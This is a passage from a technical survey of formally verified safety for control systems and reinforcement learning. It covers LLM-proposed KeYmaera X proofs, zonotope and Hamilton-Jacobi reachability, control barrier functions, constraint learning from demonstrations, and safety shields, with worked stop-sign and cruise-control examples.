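Without the option to revise earlier guesses or to have GPT-5 search for proofs, the program solved only the reactor and the oscillators. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models are much better at mathematics, so the method can probably achieve more now.

A person describes the desired strategy in ordinary language, and the program looks for conditions under which that strategy works, not for the most permissive envelope possible. For the train, the instruction was to rely on continuous braking and ignore the help of rolling resistance and air brakes. For the oscillators, it was to keep them in antiphase. If they start as exact opposites, they remain so, and their positions always add to zero.

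#### Why the proposer need not be trustworthy

A language model can produce a convincing argument with a hidden mistake, but KeYmaera X accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and rules. A wrong tactic fails, and the only harm is the time and money spent on it. The same division between searching and checking applies when a numerical optimiser rounds its results or a neural network serves as a certificate. The guarantee depends on the checker, so the strength of the model affects how often a proof is found but not how reliable an accepted proof is.

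The checker still has to be correct. KeYmaera X relies on outside programs such as Z3 and the Wolfram Engine for arithmetic, and an error in one of them could let a false statement through. Errors elsewhere in the prover tend to be less dangerous. For example, one bug wrongly blocks a valid rule, so GPT-5's script for the forest department includes several steps that prove 1 = 1 to get around it. The extra steps make the proof longer but not less reliable.

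A proof also doesn't show that the statement was the right one to prove. When GPT-5 only looks for a proof, it can't change the model or the claim. When it derives an envelope, it also chooses the starting conditions, and it could choose conditions so strict that they hardly ever apply, yet the proof would still be valid. In one experiment, Kabra and colleagues left out the step in which GPT-5 plans its strategy. The program returned verified maps for three problems, but one map described a different strategy from the one the user had asked for.

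## Approximating the set of safe states numerically

For many systems, neither a person nor a program has found an invariant, but numerical methods can still calculate roughly which states are safe. The approximate set guarantees safety only if it contains no unsafe states. It can leave out some safe ones, though a controller that stays within it will then be more cautious than necessary.

### Enclosing all reachable states

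Set-based reachability works forwards from the starting states. At each time step, a tool uses a simple shape, such as a box, to enclose every state the system can reach, and then calculates where that shape can go next. The shape may contain extra states but must not omit a reachable one. If no shape touches the unsafe set, the system is safe for the period covered. If one does, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may contain only states it cannot reach.

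The extra part can grow quickly. Take the point that circles the origin according to x′ = y, y′ = −x, and suppose it starts somewhere in a small upright square. The motion turns this square about the origin without stretching it. But an upright box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide. A tool that draws a new upright box every eighth of a lap therefore ends the lap with a box 16 times as wide as the original, although the true states fill only the original square. Shorter steps make this worse:

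| Boxes per lap | Growth in width over one lap |
|---|---|
| 8 | 16 times |
| 36 | 199 times |
| 360 | 480 times |

Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is defined by a centre and a list of vectors, called generators. It contains every point reached by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. A square is a zonotope with two generators. A tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and generators. To account for an unknown disturbance, it appends more generators. For nonlinear motion, it adds further generators to cover the approximation error.

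Even a perfect enclosure grows if the system is disturbed. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1-kilogram mass on a line that must stay within 1 metre of the origin. Disturbances can shift its position by up to 0.1 metres per second and change its velocity by up to 0.1 metres per second squared. If the mass starts at rest at the origin, then without a controller it can be up to 0.1t + 0.05t² metres away after t seconds, which exceeds the limit after 3.6 seconds. A controller can counteract the disturbances, but the enclosure's errors still accumulate. Hellwig and colleagues note in their talk slides that over long periods the enclosures generally diverge or become too conservative, so tools usually stop at a fixed time.

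An invariant removes the time limit here too, so a calculation for one decision interval is enough. A set S is a robust control invariant set if, whenever the system is in S when the controller decides, every permitted input brings it back into S by the next decision, whatever the disturbances. In between, the system may leave S but must stay within the safe states.

### Turning zonotopes into proofs

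On paper, an enclosure errs only on the side of caution. In practice, reachability tools round their numbers, and nobody has verified their highly optimised code. Hellwig and colleagues therefore use KeYmaera X to check the results, in four steps:

1. A numerical optimiser looks for the largest zonotope that is a robust control invariant set, together with the inputs to permit.
2. A program converts the rounded numbers into exact fractions.
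3. KeYmaera X encloses the motion over one decision interval. It approximates the motion by a polynomial and proves a bound on the error, by showing that the bound always grows faster than the error can.
4. KeYmaera X checks that the enclosure at the next decision lies inside the original zonotope, and that the enclosure for the whole interval lies inside the safe states.

Quantifier elimination is too slow for the fourth step, because the zonotopes typically have ten to twenty generators. Instead, an outside program looks for a witness, a set of numbers that translates every point of the inner zonotope into the coordinates of the outer one. For example, the points 0.5λ₁ + 0.3λ₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ between −1 and 1, all lie in the interval from −1 to 1. The factors 0.5 and 0.3 are a witness, because they add up to 0.8, which is less than 1. The remaining 0.2 leaves room for rounding errors, so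 the outside program can use fast, inexact arithmetic. To check the witness, KeYmaera X only has to multiply and compare fractions.

Hellwig and colleagues tried this on the mass and on a simplified jet engine with two variables, with a decision every 0.1 time units in both cases. For the mass, the proved error bound is about a ten-millionth of a metre after one interval. For the engine, whose equations contain squares and cubes, the bound on the mass flow reaches almost 0.03, although the flow is only allowed to vary between −0.2 and 0.2.

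Neither case study is a complete proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked the fourth step by looking at a plot, though their theorem would allow a formal check. Their dL model also leaves out the disturbances, which can move the mass by a centimetre in one interval, far more than the proved error bound. They give no run times. In their slides, they call the method a proof of concept and say that a person still has to transfer the results between the tools.

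### A value for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the unsafe states to compute a value V(s) for every state s. Let h(s) be the safety margin in s, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative numbers for unsafe states. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from s onwards if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as harmful as possible. A state is safe if V(s) is at least zero. The states with negative values form the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbances will make the system unsafe whatever the controller does.

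For the stop-sign car, the margin is m − x and the best action is full braking, so V = m − x − v²/2b. With b = 4, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has V = 7.5 when it is 20 metres from the sign, because it can stop 7.5 metres short. The condition V ≥ 0 is the invariant J.

Most systems have no such simple formula, but V always satisfies an equation. If time passes in steps and f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, the equation, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives it, is

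```
V(s)  =  min { h(s),  max over a of V(f(s, a)) }
```

The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one after the best action. For continuous time, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, state the corresponding differential equation:

```
min { h(s) − V(s,t),   ∂V/∂t + max over a, min over d of ∇V · f(s,a,d,t) }  =  0
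V(s, 0)  =  h(s)
```

Here f is the rate of change of the state, d is the disturbance, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. The calculation starts at t = 0 and runs backwards, so V(s, −10) covers the next 10 seconds. The equation means that neither expression is negative and at least one is zero. For the car, V stops depending on t once the time covered is long enough for the car to stop. The rate ∇V · f is then −v − va/b, which is zero under full braking and negative for every other action of a moving car, so the maximum is zero, as the equation requires.

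An exact solution would give the largest set of safe states. Solvers usually store V at the points of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 numbers, a system with four variables needs 100 million, and one with six needs a trillion. Hellwig and colleagues point out that the computation for many set-based methods grows only polynomially.

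A grid approximation can also err in either direction. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that V often has kinks, where numerical methods are inaccurate, and that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be. Without a proved error bound, the result doesn't guarantee safety.

### Value functions for hybrid systems

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) uses one value function for each mode. At each time step, the algorithm first updates every mode as if there were no jumps. It then compares the value of staying in the mode with the values after each jump the controller could choose, and keeps the largest. Where the system has to jump, the algorithm leaves out the value of staying. If the environment chooses among forced jumps, the algorithm keeps the smallest value instead. The running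 time grows linearly with the period covered, quadratically with the number of modes and exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

One example is a spacecraft near other objects. Once it starts its thrusters, they run for 60 seconds and must then cool down for 300 seconds, during which it cannot steer. It may therefore have to act long before a collision is near. In the simulations, the original controller never fires the thrusters, and a safety filter overrides it when the value function shows that waiting any longer would be unsafe. Looking up the value takes about 0.19 milliseconds.

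Borquez and colleagues also guided a real four-legged robot through an obstacle course, using a version of the equation that combines avoiding obstacles with reaching a goal. The grid covered four variables (two for position, plus heading and speed) with 70 × 70 × 40 × 5 points, or 980,000, and the calculation took about seven hours on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The robot has 12 controllable joints, far too many variables for a grid, so they treated everything the four variables leave out as a disturbance of at most 0.5 metres per second. They estimated that limit from experience, and any guarantee depends on it.

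They prove that their filter keeps a hybrid system safe, but the proof assumes the exact value function, and the algorithm only approximates it. They also warn that the algorithm may never finish for some hybrid systems, because exact reachability is undecidable. A filter that checks V only every ε seconds also has to intervene before V reaches zero, as the stop-sign car does with the test ok.

### Learning the value function

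A neural network can replace the grid and handle far more variables. One way to train it, which Solanki and colleagues trace to a method called DeepReach, is to pick random states and times and penalise the network wherever it violates the differential equation. Another is reinforcement learning, which estimates values from experience. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate results on problems with up to 80 variables. It also reports a filter for a model racing car that takes more than 16,000 inputs and also worked on a physical car.

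However, a network can err in either direction, and its error can be large at some states even when the average error is small. Jang and Xiao (2026) warn in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that rare arrangements of obstacles can lead a network to classify unsafe states as safe.

Reinforcement learning adds an error that is always on the dangerous side. To make training converge, it usually gives less weight to the distant future, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

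```
V(s)  =  (1 − γ) · h(s)  +  γ · min { h(s),  max over a of V(f(s, a)) }
```

The discounted value is never lower than the true one. Suppose a sled slides towards a wall at 1 metre per step and cannot stop, and its margin falls to −1 in the crash and stays there. The true value is −1 at every distance. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is about −0.1 at 3 metres but 0.3 at 4 metres, so the sled looks safe at 4 metres or more although the crash is certain. With γ = 0.99, it looks safe only at 13 metres or more. Values of γ closer to 1 reduce the error but make learning slower.

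Solanki and colleagues recover a guarantee by checking the trained network with dReal, the solver behind dReach. It searches the whole region for a point where the network violates the equation by more than ε₂, or differs from h at the final time T by more than ε₁. As with neural certificates, training and checking alternate until the solver shows that no such point exists. The true value at time t then differs from the network's by at most

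```
ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t)
```

With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.02, for example, the error is at most 0.03 over 1 second and 0.21 over 10 seconds. A controller that treats a state as safe only if the network's value exceeds this bound is conservative. Because the bound grows with time, the method suits short periods. The case study, a mass on a line, covers 1 second.

*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) applies a similar idea to random disturbances and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a set. However, its higher-dimensional experiments use a central estimate, which is not guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound. Jang and Xiao instead train the network to satisfy an inequality that keeps its safe set inside the true one, and then enlarge that set. They search for counterexamples during training.

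Some reinforcement learning methods use reachability only to adjust the reward. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) defines the value of a state as the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until the first violation, and a run without a violation counts as zero. With γ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps gives a value of 0.35, the same as a 35 per cent chance of an immediate violation. The learner loses reward for entering states with high values, and the penalty increases whenever recent violations exceed a budget.

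This reduced violations substantially on several of ten simulated tasks, but it does not forbid any action. Simsir and colleagues prove that if the penalty factor never reaches its upper limit, the average recorded cost of violations approaches the budget or falls below it. They note that this does not ensure that any particular policy or episode stays within the budget.

### Control barrier functions

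A filter that switches to the best action at the last moment intervenes abruptly. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a gentler alternative that adjusts the learner's action only as much as safety requires. It relies on a control barrier function, which adapts barrier certificates to systems with a choice of actions. This is a function p that is negative in every unsafe state. In every state with p ≥ 0, some available action must satisfy

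```
p′  ≥  −κ · p
```

where κ is a positive constant. The inequality lets p shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero. If the controller always satisfies it, p never falls below p(0)·e^(−κt), so a system that starts with p ≥ 0 remains safe.

In many models, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the action, and so does p′. The action closest to the learner's that satisfies the inequality can then be found by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. A computer can solve small quadratic programs many times a second.

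For the car, p = m − x − v²/2b is a suitable function, since full braking always gives p′ = 0. If the learner proposes the acceleration a_L, the quadratic program is:

```
minimise    (a − a_L)²
subject to  −v − (v/b) · a  ≥  −κ · p      and      −b ≤ a ≤ A
```

Suppose b = 4, A = 2 and κ = 1, and the car is 20 metres before the sign, travelling at 10 metres per second, so p = 7.5. The first constraint is −10 − 2.5a ≥ −7.5, which simplifies to a ≤ −1. If the learner proposes a = 2, the filter replaces it with the closest permitted action, a = −1, and the car brakes gently. If the learner proposes a = −3, the filter leaves it unchanged because it already satisfies the constraint.

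The guarantee assumes that the controller can adjust the action at every instant. If it chooses an action only every half second and κ is 5, the constraint is a ≤ 11, so the filter allows the acceleration of 2 and the car overshoots the sign, as in the earlier example. With κ = 1, the car is still safe after half a second, but p has fallen to 3.84, below the lower bound of 4.55 that follows from the inequality. A smaller κ or an added margin can compensate for the delay, but makes the controller more cautious.

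The method also needs a valid p, and finding one is as hard as finding an invariant. The obvious choice p = m − x fails for the same reason that x ≤ m is not an invariant. A valid p may exclude some safe states, since the set p ≥ 0 is an invariant but may be smaller than the largest one. A guessed or learned p does not guarantee safety until someone proves that a suitable action always exists.

#### Jumps between modes

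The inequality restricts how fast p may change while the system moves, but a jump can change the state or the equations instantly. Suppose the last 20 metres before the sign are wet, and the brakes there achieve only 2 metres per second squared. A car that reaches the wet part at 10 metres per second has p = 7.5 by the dry-road formula but p = −5 by the wet-road formula. It becomes unsafe the moment it crosses over, although its position and speed have not changed.

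As with invariants, each mode therefore needs its own function, and the functions must be consistent at every forced jump. In the example, the function for the dry road must ensure that the car enters the wet part at no more than √80 (about 8.9) metres per second. This can require planning several modes ahead. A jumping robot has no control while it is in the air, so the function for standing must account for where the robot will land.

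The hybrid value function of Borquez and colleagues includes such effects automatically because it accounts for the value after each jump. They note that work on hybrid control barrier functions mostly starts from a proposed function, which is often valid only locally, learned from data, or designed for one type of system.

### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the unsafe set. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer the constraint from the behaviour of a safe expert. It first trains a learner only to maximise reward, then trains a classifier to distinguish the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. It forbids the states that only the learner visits, retrains the learner under this constraint, and repeats the cycle.

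Qadri and colleagues prove that the result is the backward reachable tube rather than the unsafe set itself, such as the positions of trees in a forest. An expert who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting one is unavoidable, so the demonstrations are the same whether the expert is avoiding the trees or the tube. The theorem assumes that the program solves each training problem perfectly and that the expert's behaviour is varied enough to cover every state outside the tube.

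In an experiment with a simulated car and a round obstacle, neither assumption held exactly. Qadri and colleagues inferred a constraint from about 200 demonstrations and compared it with a tube they had calculated on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid. They did this for an agile car and for a sluggish one that could change its speed and direction less. The inferred sets resembled the calculated tubes, and the sluggish car had the larger one. They attribute the remaining errors to states that too few demonstrations covered. Such errors can make the inferred set too large or too small, so the inferred constraint does not guarantee safety.

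The tube depends on the vehicle, so a constraint inferred from one vehicle may be wrong for another. From perfect demonstrations by cars that brake at 4 metres per second squared, the program would infer v² ≤ 8(m − x) for the stop sign. At 10 metres per second, this requires a distance of at least 12.5 metres to the sign. A sports car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs only 6.25 metres, so the constraint is too strict for it. A lorry that brakes at 2 needs 25 metres. A filter that enforces the constraint would let the lorry get as close as 12.5 metres at that speed, and the lorry would then pass the sign at about 7 metres per second even under full braking.

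Qadri and colleagues consider a learner that plans its whole route under the constraint, unlike a filter that checks only the current state. If the demonstrations come from a vehicle so agile that its tube is no larger than the unsafe set, a sluggish learner of this kind can reuse the constraint, because it still has to plan a route that never enters the unsafe set. They suggest collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the inferred constraints forbid. The result should approximate the true unsafe set, from which one could calculate a separate tube for each new vehicle.

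## Enforcing the constraint while a controller learns

Engineers can impose a constraint on a learning controller as a hard rule or a soft one. A hard rule blocks every forbidden action the learner proposes, while a soft rule allows these actions but reduces the learner's reward. Soft rules are easier to use because they don't require a model of the system, but a safety proof covers the learner only if the rule is hard.

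### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest soft rule is a penalty. Suppose that braking late saves a car time worth 2 points per trip, but makes it pass the stop sign on one trip in 100. If the penalty for passing the sign is 100 points, late braking loses 1 point per trip on average and gains 2, so a learner that maximises reward will brake late. A penalty of 1,000 points would prevent this, but the learner would still brake later if it found a way to gain 1 point per trip while passing the sign only once in 10,000 trips.

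A limit on expected cost avoids the need to choose a penalty. Suppose each overrun has a cost of 1 and the average cost may be at most 0.01 per trip. A car that overruns the sign on one trip in 100 meets this limit, though it will overrun about 100 times in 10,000 trips. The failures can also be concentrated in particular conditions. If it rains on 1 per cent of trips, a car that always stops correctly on dry roads and overruns the sign every time it rains also meets the limit.

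A limit of zero would exclude both cars, but nobody can measure an expected cost exactly. After 1,000 trips without an overrun, one can only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Hunt and colleagues therefore consider guarantees in expectation insufficient where a failure must never happen.

A proved model can make a soft rule more informative. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch turn a ModelPlex monitor into a number that measures how far an action is from violating it. They replace each inequality with the difference between its two sides, each "and" with a minimum, and each "or" with a maximum, as in the algorithm for δ-decisions. For the car that travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and decides every half second, the test for accelerating is 8(m − x) ≥ 163.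 The difference is 5 at 21 metres from the sign and −3 at 20 metres. A learner that accelerates at 20 metres therefore loses reward at once, instead of seconds later when it passes the sign.

Qian and Mitsch apply the penalty only when the margin is negative, because rewarding large margins could teach the car to drive needlessly slowly. They also rescale parts of the formula, since margins in metres and in metres per second are not comparable. In a simulated drive through zones with different speed limits, training with one such reward converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a hand-made reward. Some of the trained cars were still too fast when a lower limit began, and Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a hard rule to prevent this.

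Another version, potential-based shaping, rewards the learner whenever the margin grows and penalizes it whenever the margin shrinks. Over a whole trip these rewards and penalties cancel out, apart from the values at the start and end, so the best policy remains the same. This stops a learner from collecting the extra reward instead of doing its task, but if the best policy was unsafe before shaping, it still is.

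### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods for imposing a hard rule into replacement, projection and masking. Suppose the same car is 17.5 metres from the sign and can choose any acceleration from −4 to 2. If it keeps its speed for half a second, it will have 12.5 metres left, which is exactly its braking distance, so the safe choices are those from −4 to 0.

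Replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, either a fixed fallback such as full braking or a random safe action. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the learner's choice, as the quadratic program for barrier functions does. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. If there are only a few actions, masking removes the unsafe ones from the list. For a continuous range, it can rescale the learner's output, here from [−4, 2] to [−4, 0].

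| Learner's output | Replacement by full braking | Random replacement | Projection | Masking by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | Anything from −4 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4 | Anything from −4 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Projection changes the learner's choice least, but it tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set. After half a second at acceleration 0, the car has 12.5 metres left and must brake fully. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row reduced the set of safe actions to almost nothing in the same way. Small numerical errors then sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution.

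### Two early systems

Justified speculative control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, uses masking. Before each decision, a monitor checks whether the system's last movement agreed with the model. If it did, the learner may choose only actions that the safety proof covers. They proved that the system then stays safe during training with any learning algorithm, provided the model accurately describes the environment.

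They tested this on a simulated cruise control, which has to follow another car without hitting it or losing track of it. After training, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable:

| Training steps | Constraint | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | No | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
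| 100,000 | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The constraint prevented every crash, but even after 100,000 steps the car fell behind from 96 per cent of the starting states. Always increasing the distance is safe in this model, and the simple learning algorithm rarely found anything better. The constrained learner still followed steadily in more cases than the unconstrained one.

In that experiment, the software had access to the exact positions of both cars. Hunt and colleagues removed this assumption in 2020 with verifiably safe reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives only images. A separate neural network locates the objects that matter for safety. The researchers trained this network by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background in many positions. The monitor uses the detected positions to check each proposed action, and the program replaces a forbidden action with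 a random safe one.

They compared this system with the same learning algorithm without the monitor on four simulated tasks. The numbers are medians of at least four training runs:

| Task | Reward without monitor | Reward with monitor | Unsafe actions without monitor | Unsafe actions with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some symbols, avoiding others | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
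| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new rubbish, and the learner earns reward for cleaning it up. The reward therefore encourages collisions, but the monitor blocks them without anyone having to correct the reward.

Hunt and colleagues also proved that the monitor does not stop the learner from finding the best safe policy. For the learner, the monitor is part of the environment. If the learner proposes a forbidden action 30 per cent of the time in some state, the result is the same as if it had spread that 30 per cent evenly over the safe actions. Every policy run with the monitor therefore earns the same reward as some safe policy, so an algorithm that finds the best policy with the monitor in place has found the best one the monitor allows.

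The zeros in the last column follow from a theorem with four assumptions:

- The detector locates every relevant object to within a known distance.
- The system starts in a safe state, and at least one safe action is available in every state it reaches through safe actions.
- The model of the plant includes every movement that can really occur.
- The model of the controller includes the real effect of every action.

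These assumptions, which Hunt and colleagues call mild, are easy to satisfy in a simulator, but on a real road the first fails if the detector misses a single pedestrian.

There must also be a proof that the constraint is correct. The paper illustrates its method with a test for a range of accelerations, but that test fails for gentle braking at very low speed, so a sound prover could not have proved it correct. For the cruise-control task, Hunt and colleagues used a different model, which Quesel and colleagues had verified.

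### Why a fallback is enough

The test ok avoids the general reachability problem because it only checks that full braking will still be safe at the next decision, rather than computing everything the car could do in future. If the test fails, the car brakes immediately, which the previous check confirmed would be safe.

This also makes the check fast. Krasowski and colleagues note that replacement by a fallback can take the same time however many actions there are, whereas masking has to check every action. But the rule also forbids some safe actions. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop might still steer around it, but a rule whose only fallback is braking would never let the car get that close.

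For systems without a formula for the invariant, a program can look for a fallback while the system runs, as Krasowski and colleagues describe for model predictive control. Before each action, an optimiser searches for a plan of, say, 20 steps that starts with the proposed action and ends in a set of states where the system can stay safely forever, such as at a standstill. If it finds a plan, the system takes the first step and keeps the rest as its fallback. Otherwise, the system follows the rest of the previous plan.

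Each search covers only 20 steps, but the guarantee has no time limit, because the latest successful plan always leads to a place where the system can remain. The optimiser may miss a plan that exists, in which case the system rejects a safe action but stays safe.

A stopped car is not always safe, since another vehicle may drive into it. Krasowski and colleagues say that engineers therefore often weaken the safety statement to exclude unavoidable accidents that others cause. They also know of no simple way to include moving obstacles in the optimisation without losing the guarantee.

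### Comparisons between methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three kinds of hard rule on an inverted pendulum and on a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same invariant throughout and ran five learning algorithms ten times each. The constrained learners never violated safety, while the unconstrained learners still did so after their performance had levelled off.

On the quadcopter, random replacement earned the highest average reward and needed the fewest interventions. Masking worked well with short lists of actions but had mixed results with continuous actions. The rescaling method can only use a box of safe actions with the same centre as the full range, so it often excludes many other safe actions.

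After an override, the learning algorithm can treat either the proposed or the executed action as the one that produced the result. It can also subtract a penalty from the reward for the unsafe proposal. The penalty worked best with both replacement and projection, and learners trained with it earned more reward than unconstrained learners.

Fulton and colleagues had reported the opposite in 2019. In their experiments with a learner that used images, penalties for rejected actions reduced performance and did not steer the learner away from unsafe states. Neither study covers enough tasks to show when such a penalty helps. Safety does not depend on the penalty as long as the hard rule stays in place.

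When the rule takes effect also matters. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared learners trained with a shield, a runtime component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, with learners given one only after training. In a cruise-control task, the average cost was 6,912 with the shield present during training and 11,371 with the shield added later. A controller trained without a shield may rely on actions that the shield then blocks. Choosing the replacement actions more carefully reduced the higher figure by only about 5 per cent.

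Brorholt and colleagues also trained learners without a shield, using penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000. Higher penalties reduced violations but did not reliably prevent them.

### Shields on a grid of cells

The shields in these experiments are tables that a program computes from a simulator. The program divides the state space into small cells and lists, for each cell and action, all the cells where the system might be at the next decision. It deletes the unsafe cells, then keeps deleting cells in which every action might lead to a deleted cell, until nothing changes. The process ends because the number of cells is finite. In each remaining cell, the shield allows only the actions that cannot lead to a deleted cell.

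One example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion. The player can hit the ball every tenth of a second, but only when it is at least 4 metres above the ground. The ball loses a random share of its speed at each bounce, so the system combines discrete jumps, continuous motion and chance.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the list of possible next cells is complete. Making sure of this means solving a reachability problem for every cell and action, though only over one decision interval. They did this with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses all reachable states, and also with the faster method that Uppaal Coshy uses, which simulates a few points in each cell and can miss runs from the others:

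| Method | Time for 3.6 million cells | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 hours 30 minutes | Start classified as unsafe |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 hours 5 minutes | Shield with a guarantee |
| Simulation from 16 points per cell | 19 minutes | Shield without a guarantee |

With the longer time step, the enclosures were so large that the program found no safe strategy, although one exists.

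Brorholt and colleagues tested the faster shields with a controller that acts at random, since a trained one might seldom attempt anything unsafe. With larger cells and only four points in each, they found an unsafe run. With 16 points, they found none in a million episodes, which means, with 99 per cent confidence, that at most about one episode in 200,000 is unsafe. But this bound applies only to the simulator and the random controller. A learner that gained reward from a gap in the shield could reach that gap far more often.

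Their results for a voltage converter show that a shield can pass this test even if its table is incomplete. With coarse cells and two test points per dimension, the shield had no failures. With three or four points, the program found more transitions and reported that no strategy was safe from the start, a problem that smaller cells solved.

### When the model is wrong

If a safety constraint is proved using a model with the wrong physics, the proof does not guarantee safety on the real system. A model monitor can detect the mismatch, but someone still has to decide what the system should do next.

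Justified speculative control lifts the constraint in this case and lets the learner try any action, since the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer tested this by moving the two cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent. The learned policies led to a crash for 3 to 7 of the 12,848 starting states, compared with more than 10,500 for the unconstrained learner. At a probability of 50 per cent, the number rose to 41, or to 34 if the learner also earned reward for returning to states that the model describes. These numbers are small, but the safety theorem does not cover these runs.

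Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single model with a set of candidates, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take an action only if every remaining candidate allows it. After each step, the program removes the candidates that do not fit what happened. Suppose an engineer knows only that a car's brakes achieve 2, 3 or 4 metres per second squared. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the candidates give:

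| Braking rate | Speed after braking for half a second | Distance needed before it may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 m/s | 35.5 m |
| 3 | 8.5 m/s | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 8 m/s | 20.4 m |

At first, the car may accelerate at this speed only if it is at least 35.5 metres from the sign. If it brakes for half a second and slows to 8 metres per second, the program can remove the two weaker candidates, and the required distance falls to 20.4 metres. Accelerating would give no information about the brakes. Fulton and Platzer therefore describe a variant that favours actions for which the candidates predict different results, provided all of them allow the action.

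Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate and there is always an action that all remaining candidates allow. If the brakes achieve only 1.5, none of the three candidates is accurate and the guarantee does not apply. To get a wide range of candidates, they wrote programs that change a model and its proof together. For example, one program adds a disturbance to the motion, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle.

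A cruise-control simulation multiplied the car's acceleration by an unknown factor that could change between episodes. The method avoided all violations over 1,000 training episodes and had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control.

### Shields that adapt

Braking strength can take any value within a range, so a short list of candidates may not contain the right one. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues instead contain bounds on the unknown quantities, which the system improves as it gathers measurements. In one of their examples, a train that receives the command u accelerates at rate θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₂, a full braking command of −B slows the train at a rate of at least

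```
θ₁ · B − φ₂
```

Suppose B is 4 and the initial bounds are θ₁ = 0.8 and φ₂ = 0.7. The guaranteed braking rate is then 2.5, and a train travelling at 10 metres per second needs 20 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.2, the rate rises to 3.6 and the stopping distance falls to 13.9 metres.

Feng and colleagues prove the shield safe for all possible values of the bounds, so updating the bounds requires no new proof. They also require that better bounds can only enlarge the invariant. Otherwise, a train that counted as safe could stop counting as safe after a new measurement, perhaps with no permitted action left.

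The program can estimate θ by dividing the difference between two measured accelerations by the difference between the commands that produced them. Because the measurements contain random errors, a single estimate may be far off, but many together give a bound that is wrong only with a small probability. This guarantee depends on the errors having the assumed distribution, and the engineer has to prove that each estimation rule follows from the assumptions. Feng and colleagues also let a learner decide how to distribute the permitted probability of error over time.

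Some knowledge becomes outdated. In the example of a train on a changing slope, a measurement describes the slope only where it was taken. The bound on the slope therefore has to rise at a rate of k·v as the train moves on, where v is the train's speed and k limits how quickly the slope can change along the track. Without new measurements, the shield becomes stricter again.

### Systems without known equations

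All the shields above need a model or a simulator. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) instead constrains the learned policy itself and does not need the system's equations. It forces the policy to be affine in a region around the unsafe states, so the action there is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. Training must choose the weights so that the action pushes the system away from the unsafe states. If the region has flat sides, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, which makes the policy much easier to check in that region than an arbitrary neural network.

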